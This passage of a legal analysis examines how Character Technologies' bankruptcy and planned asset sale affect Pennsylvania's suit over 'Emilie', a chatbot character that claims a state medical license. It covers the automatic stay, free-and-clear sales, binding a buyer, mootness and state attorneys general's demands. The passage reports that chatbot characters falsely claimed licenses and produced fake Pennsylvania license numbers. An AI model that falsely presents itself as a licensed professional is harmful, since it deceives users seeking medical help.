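Section 362(b)(4) contains an exception for a government enforcing its "police and regulatory power," its general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. The government can start or continue such a case and enforce any resulting judgment except a money judgment. A state could therefore win a fine during the bankruptcy, but that judgment alone would not let it collect the money ahead of other creditors.

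Courts applying the exception usually ask whether the government is protecting the public or its own finances, and whether it is enforcing public policy or settling a private dispute. Pennsylvania should do well on both. Licensing doctors is a standard use of the police power, and the state wants only an order to stop unlawful practice, with no payment to itself or to any user.

The state also has a helpful precedent in *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984). A coal company had filed for bankruptcy without repairing environmental damage from its mines. Pennsylvania then obtained an injunction from the Commonwealth Court, where the Character.AI suit is pending, requiring the company to make the repairs. The bankruptcy court ruled that the stay barred the state's action because the repairs would use money that could otherwise go to creditors.

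The Third Circuit reversed that ruling, holding that an order to prevent future harm does not become a money judgment just because obeying it costs money. Its decisions bind Delaware's bankruptcy court. Character Technologies could argue that an order against doctor characters would lower the platform's value and hurt its creditors, but the coal company's creditors faced a similar loss.

Pennsylvania would still be unwise to take the exception to the stay for granted. Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* reports that a bankruptcy judge chided New Jersey's attorney general for assuming that the stay did not cover her lawsuit against an alleged seller of gun kits. The judge also ruled that the seller had improperly tried to move the suit to bankruptcy court.

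If a state wrongly assumes that the stay doesn't cover its suit, a court may treat anything it wins as void. Pennsylvania could avoid that risk by asking Shannon to confirm that its suit is exempt. It is unclear whether the state has done so, and there is no known ruling on how the stay affects the suit. Even if the suit is exempt, Shannon could halt it with a separate order, but the company would have to request and justify that order.

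A quick victory for the state might not settle the fiction defense. The Pennsylvania Department of State warned in the notice attached to its petition that the case could proceed without the company if it failed to respond. If the company missed its September 1 deadline, the state could seek a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not defend itself. A bankrupt company about to sell its platform has little reason to pay lawyers for a long fight. But if the company does not contest the case, the judge might never have to consider what the disclaimers mean, and the judgment would be a weak precedent. A settlement would also leave the question open.

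### Would the buyer have to obey an order?

Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances." Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code allows a sale free of other parties' interests in the property under any of five conditions. For example, the sale is allowed if the holder of the interest consents, or if a court could force the holder to accept money instead. Such a sale usually brings a higher price because bidders do not have to guess which of the seller's debts and lawsuits will follow the assets.

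The Third Circuit has interpreted an "interest" in property to include much more than claims like mortgages. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), American Airlines had bought the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA. The court held that American took the assets free of some employees' pending discrimination complaints and some flight attendants' right to travel vouchers from an earlier sex discrimination settlement. Smirks and Pangs could cite this decision to argue that it is buying a chatbot platform without the lawsuit over Emilie.

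Pennsylvania can answer that its demand, unlike the TWA employees' claims, cannot be converted into money. No payment to the medical board would make it lawful for a character to keep claiming a false license. In *In re Torwico Electronics* (1993), the Third Circuit held that New Jersey's demand for a hazardous waste cleanup was not a "claim" under bankruptcy law, because the state was trying to end a continuing danger and had no right to a payment. *Torwico* concerned the bankrupt company's own duties rather than a buyer's, so it supports Pennsylvania's position but does not decide the issue.

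A free and clear sale can protect Smirks and Pangs from liability for what Character Technologies did, but not for the buyer's own violations after the sale. If a character claims a Pennsylvania medical license in January, the new owner's AI model will have generated that claim on its own service. The Medical Practice Act would apply to the new owner as it applies to Character Technologies now. Judges often write sale orders that preserve a government's power to regulate the new owner, and the states could request that here.

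An order against Character Technologies is less certain to bind the buyer. An injunction normally binds the company it names, along with its agents and others who knowingly help it disobey. Courts sometimes bind a company that buys the business too. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), a company bought a bottling business knowing that the seller had unlawfully fired a driver. The Supreme Court allowed the federal labor board to order the buyer to reinstate him.

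Smirks and Pangs would continue the same business and probably knows about Pennsylvania's suit, since the attorneys general described it in bankruptcy court. But *Golden State* was a labor case about a violation the board had already found. No court has found that Character Technologies violated the Medical Practice Act, and a contested ruling before December 31 is unlikely.

Pennsylvania could ask the Commonwealth Court to add Smirks and Pangs to the existing suit, or it could file a new one, which would take longer but might be stronger. An investigator could repeat the conversation after the sale and save screenshots showing which disclaimers appeared. The state's lawyers could also explain why the character's words count as the company's own, which they did not do in the existing suit. If the new owner kept the current notices, it could raise the same fiction defense, and a court could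 finally rule on it.

### When would there be nothing left to decide?

Courts generally dismiss a case as moot when a ruling can no longer make a practical difference. A shutdown would probably make this case moot. If neither buyer completed a purchase and the company turned off its servers, Emilie could no longer claim to hold a license, and an order to stop would prohibit conduct that had already ended.

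The state's decision not to seek money makes the suit easier to continue during the bankruptcy, but it also leaves the court nothing to decide once the conduct stops. A suit seeking penalties for past violations could continue after a shutdown, even if the state had little hope of collecting.

The sale could moot the current suit almost as easily, even if Emilie stayed online. Character Technologies would still exist as a legal entity and have money to distribute to creditors, but another company would control the characters. Ordering the old company to stop would accomplish little unless the court could also bind the buyer.

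Pennsylvania could argue that a company can always start again. In *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), a nude dancing club in Pennsylvania closed while the Supreme Court was considering whether the city could require its dancers to wear some clothing. The owner was 72 and said he had retired. The Court decided the case anyway, partly because the club's corporation still existed and could go back into business. Character Technologies would find it much harder to restart after selling its brand, app and AI models. The Erie case also differed because the city had lost in the court below and was still bound by that ruling.

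Pennsylvania's courts can decide a moot case if it raises a question of great public importance, or if the conduct is likely to recur but end each time before a court can rule. The first exception is more promising, because chatbots on at least five other services have produced false Pennsylvania license numbers. But the state could also sue the companies that run those services, and a judge might reasonably prefer to wait for a defendant that still has a business to protect and so a reason to argue the other side.

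### What the attorneys general want from a buyer

The bankruptcy could change how Character.AI handles doctor characters even if no court rules on Emilie. On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice of interest. A party files such a notice to tell the court that it has a stake in the case and to reserve its rights, without objecting to anything (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining notice of interest*). Pennsylvania's attorney general signed the notice, although the Pennsylvania Department of State brought the suit over Emilie.

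According to Bot Mutiny, the attorneys general wrote that state investigations had found possible violations involving chatbots posing as licensed professionals. The states tried to negotiate terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. They now want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, and to stop making misleading claims about whether characters are human. They also reserved the right to bring enforcement actions.

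The states want these characters removed rather than labeled with clearer disclaimers. Their request, like the order Pennsylvania seeks, could cover every doctor character or only those that claim to be licensed. A buyer could agree to either version voluntarily, which would avoid most of the First Amendment problems a court order would raise.

The attorneys general also warned that the company's restrictions on minors' chats are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer may be able to drop the company's warnings about professional advice just as easily, since a disclosure law like California's does not require them.

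On November 6, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for the remaining assets contained none of the states' nine conditions. Shannon could still include conditions in the order approving the sale. The company has said that Smirks and Pangs is committed to its "high safety and privacy standards," but this is unlikely to reassure Pennsylvania, which considers the company's doctor characters unlawful.

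Forty-two attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, filed a formal objection on November 20. It mostly concerns the sale of user data, which includes private thoughts that users shared with "therapist" and "physician" characters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). But *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the states also asked Shannon to exclude AI models trained on certain sensitive data from the sale. If he agreed, Smirks and Pangs might have to shut the platform down or run it on another developer's model. If they switched models, whether Emilie still claimed to be licensed would depend partly on how the other developer had trained its model.
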